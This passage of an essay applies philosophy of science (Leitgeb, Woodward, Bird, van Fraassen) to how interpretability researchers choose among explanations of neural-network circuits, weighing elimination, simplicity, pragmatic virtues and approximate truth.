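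Prasetya supports the proposal with Hannes Leitgeb's theory that we should believe a claim if its probability is high and would stay high if we learned other things we consider possible. Good explanations can provide this stability. Suppose 600 of 1,000 heavy smokers have cancer, and a misleading batch of 100 more contains no cases. The raw frequency falls to 600 ÷ 1,100, or about 55 percent. According to Kevin McCain and Ted Poston, someone who also knows that smoking causes cancer should keep their estimate closer to 60 percent.

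In that example, the explanation stabilises our estimate for Smith, not our confidence in the explanation. To connect the two, Prasetya appeals to W. V. Quine's idea that we prefer small changes to our beliefs, so we hold on to explanations that keep the rest of our beliefs steady. But reluctance to give up an explanation isn't evidence that it is true, even if Quine's idea may describe how people behave. Astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, because they had much other evidence for the theory, but an interpretability researcher seldom has as much evidence for a circuit.

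### Ruling out the alternatives

Woodward rejects inference to the best explanation altogether. In his view, explaining an outcome means identifying what it depends on, so that we can say what would have happened if those things had been different. We can judge how much a hypothesis would explain if it were true without having any evidence that it is true. He compares this with prediction. A method for predicting the future from very little data would be extremely valuable if it were accurate, but that is no reason to think it is accurate.

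Woodward's 2024 draft gives an example close to the situation in interpretability. The genetic influence on diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia typically comes from a very large number of genes that each have a small effect, although it would be convenient if we could predict these diseases from a few genes. It would be equally convenient if a few attention heads produced each behaviour of a language model.

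He argues that scientists don't treat simplicity as evidence in the way that inference to the best explanation requires. Suppose two quantities, X and Y, rise and fall together, and we know that Y doesn't cause X. The hypothesis that X causes Y needs one causal connection, while the hypothesis that a third factor causes both needs an extra factor and two connections. A careful scientist would do an experiment rather than favour the first hypothesis because it is simpler. If the third factor turned out to be the cause, it would be strange to call this a worse explanation, since it would fully account for the pattern. In a network, X and Y could be the activations of an earlier and a later head, and the experiment would be to overwrite X and see whether Y changes.

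Woodward makes the same argument about unification, comparing one common cause with two. A Bayesian can accept much of this argument. Both hypotheses can give the observed correlation the same probability, so the evidence doesn't favour either, and a Bayesian who prefers the single cause must put that preference in the prior. Whether anything justifies such a prior remains in dispute. Woodward does value grand unifications in physics, such as Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, but he values them because they correctly answer questions that earlier theories could not.

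His alternative is inference to the only explanation, which he adapts from the philosopher Alexander Bird. It has four steps:

1. The phenomenon has some explanation.
2. The hypotheses on the list are its only potential explanations.
3. Evidence and accepted theory rule out all but one of them.
4. The remaining hypothesis explains the phenomenon, and we should accept it.

How well a hypothesis would explain the phenomenon still helps us decide which hypotheses are worth testing. Bird thinks the virtues can also make one hypothesis more plausible than another, even though only elimination provides knowledge.

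The third step suits neural networks well because a researcher can copy a network, intervene on any component and rerun the same input as often as they like. Architecture can also rule out hypotheses without an experiment. In a model such as GPT-2, an attention head can't read text that comes after its own position, so any hypothesis that requires this is false, however well it would explain the output.

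Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a region on both sides of its brain predicts what it will do. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. They concluded that either side can sustain the activity and that the connection between them lets one side restore the other. This explanation combines elements of the original possibilities.

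Elimination can mislead researchers who insist on ending with exactly one explanation. If two attention heads are interchangeable, a researcher who considers only "the first head does it" and "the second head does it" might reject both, or reject one after testing it and accept the other without a test.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation can only select from hypotheses someone has thought of. If these are all false, the best of them is false too. Defenders usually reply that the best explanation must also be good enough. This requirement helps when all the available explanations are poor, but false explanations of networks can score very well on the usual measures, and some recover 100 percent of the loss under causal scrubbing.

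The objection also applies to Woodward's second step. Suppose a researcher's three hypotheses have probabilities of 20, 15 and 5 percent, leaving a 60 percent chance that the true explanation is one nobody has proposed. If experiments rule out the two less probable hypotheses without changing the relative odds of the remaining possibilities, the probability of the surviving hypothesis rises to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.60), or 25 percent. A researcher who assumed that the list was complete would wrongly conclude that it was 100 percent.

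If researchers had refuted the matrix account of networks that multiply group elements, they might have accepted the coset account as the only one left, or the reverse. Neither of the teams that proposed these accounts had considered Wu and colleagues' account, which implies the evidence for both.

Woodward replies that scientists can often generate the alternatives systematically. Physicists describe the possible rivals to general relativity with a small set of measurable quantities and principles, so one experiment can exclude a whole class of theories, including those nobody has written down. Interpretability has a few tests like this. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, for example, the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs. This counts against any account, proposed or not, in which that distance makes no difference.

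A systematic search still depends on the vocabulary people give it. Even Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search of their XOR network could not have described a neuron as counting its inputs, because it allowed only yes-or-no values. Automated searches have the same limit. For example, a program that looks for important attention heads can't identify a pattern spread across many heads.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis too. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the current task after excluding the individually selective neurons. Testing hypotheses about single selective neurons, however thoroughly, would have missed this organisation. Researchers can guard against this by looking for the same computation at neighbouring levels, for example by checking whether a pattern across many neurons still works without the neuron that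 seemed responsible.

### Virtues as practical advantages

Van Fraassen also holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories that are correct about everything observable. On this view, simplicity and explanatory power are pragmatic virtues, which make a theory more useful to us but give us no further reason to think it is true.

His position is most controversial when it concerns things nobody can observe, such as electrons. A network has no such hidden parts, so an account that was correct about every weight, activation and intervention could be wrong about little else. If two accounts agreed on all of these, it would be natural to treat them as two descriptions of the same mechanism and choose the more convenient one. The pragmatic view is therefore quite plausible for the last stage of a comparison, when experiments no longer distinguish the accounts.

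It is less plausible before then. A researcher who has tested a circuit on a few hundred sentences has seen a tiny share of the possible evidence and wants to know how the network will behave on other inputs. If a virtue predicts success on new inputs, finding it in an explanation is a reason to believe at least that the explanation will continue to fit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as a form of fruitfulness. For example, researchers test whether a sparse autoencoder's features help to remove knowledge from a model or build a more robust classifier. Success at such a task is evidence for the specific claims it relies on. It may not support the rest of the explanation, because editing a feature can change an answer in the intended direction even if the researcher has misunderstood what the feature represents.

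### What "true" means for an approximate account

No short account of a large network is exactly true. If only exact truth counted, every circuit in the literature would be false, and the question of whether virtues lead to truth would have an uninteresting answer. Woodward faces the same problem in physics, because Newton's theory of gravity is wrong about strong gravitational fields and very high speeds. He calls a theory effectively correct if the dependencies it describes hold to a good approximation within a stated domain. In that sense, Newton's theory correctly explains the tides.

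For a network, an explanation's domain has to include interventions as well as inputs. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit is approximately right about how GPT-2 produces the name in normal operation, but badly wrong about what happens after researchers remove certain sets of heads. Whether the account is true has no clear answer unless we say which of these cases it is meant to cover.

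Woodward thinks that general relativity and Newton's theory are not rivals where both apply, because they make nearly the same predictions there. A rough account of a network can likewise be compatible with a more detailed one. But many circuit hypotheses also claim that nothing outside the circuit matters. The original hypothesis about the parenthesis checker made this claim, and the check on the first parenthesis contradicted it. Without the claim, the hypothesis would have been incomplete but not false.

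Higher-level accounts may also hold for more models and more stages of training. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A description of the algorithm can therefore be true of many models even when a list of components is true of only one model at one moment. Where both hold, they are equally true, but knowing the algorithm lets us answer more questions about what would happen in a different model.

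Philosophers also disagree about whether an effectively correct account has to name real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require it, and reject an explanation in which the ether pushes a pen off a desk. Woodward requires only that the account get the dependencies right. He thinks Newton's theory still explains the planets' motions, even though general relativity has no gravitational force, because the theory correctly describes how those motions depend on masses and distances. On his view, it doesn't matter whether a network really contains matrices or cosets, as long as the account correctly predicts what each intervention would change.

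For networks, this relaxed standard needs a limit on how researchers match an account's terms to activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any limit, almost every algorithm for a task would get the dependencies right.
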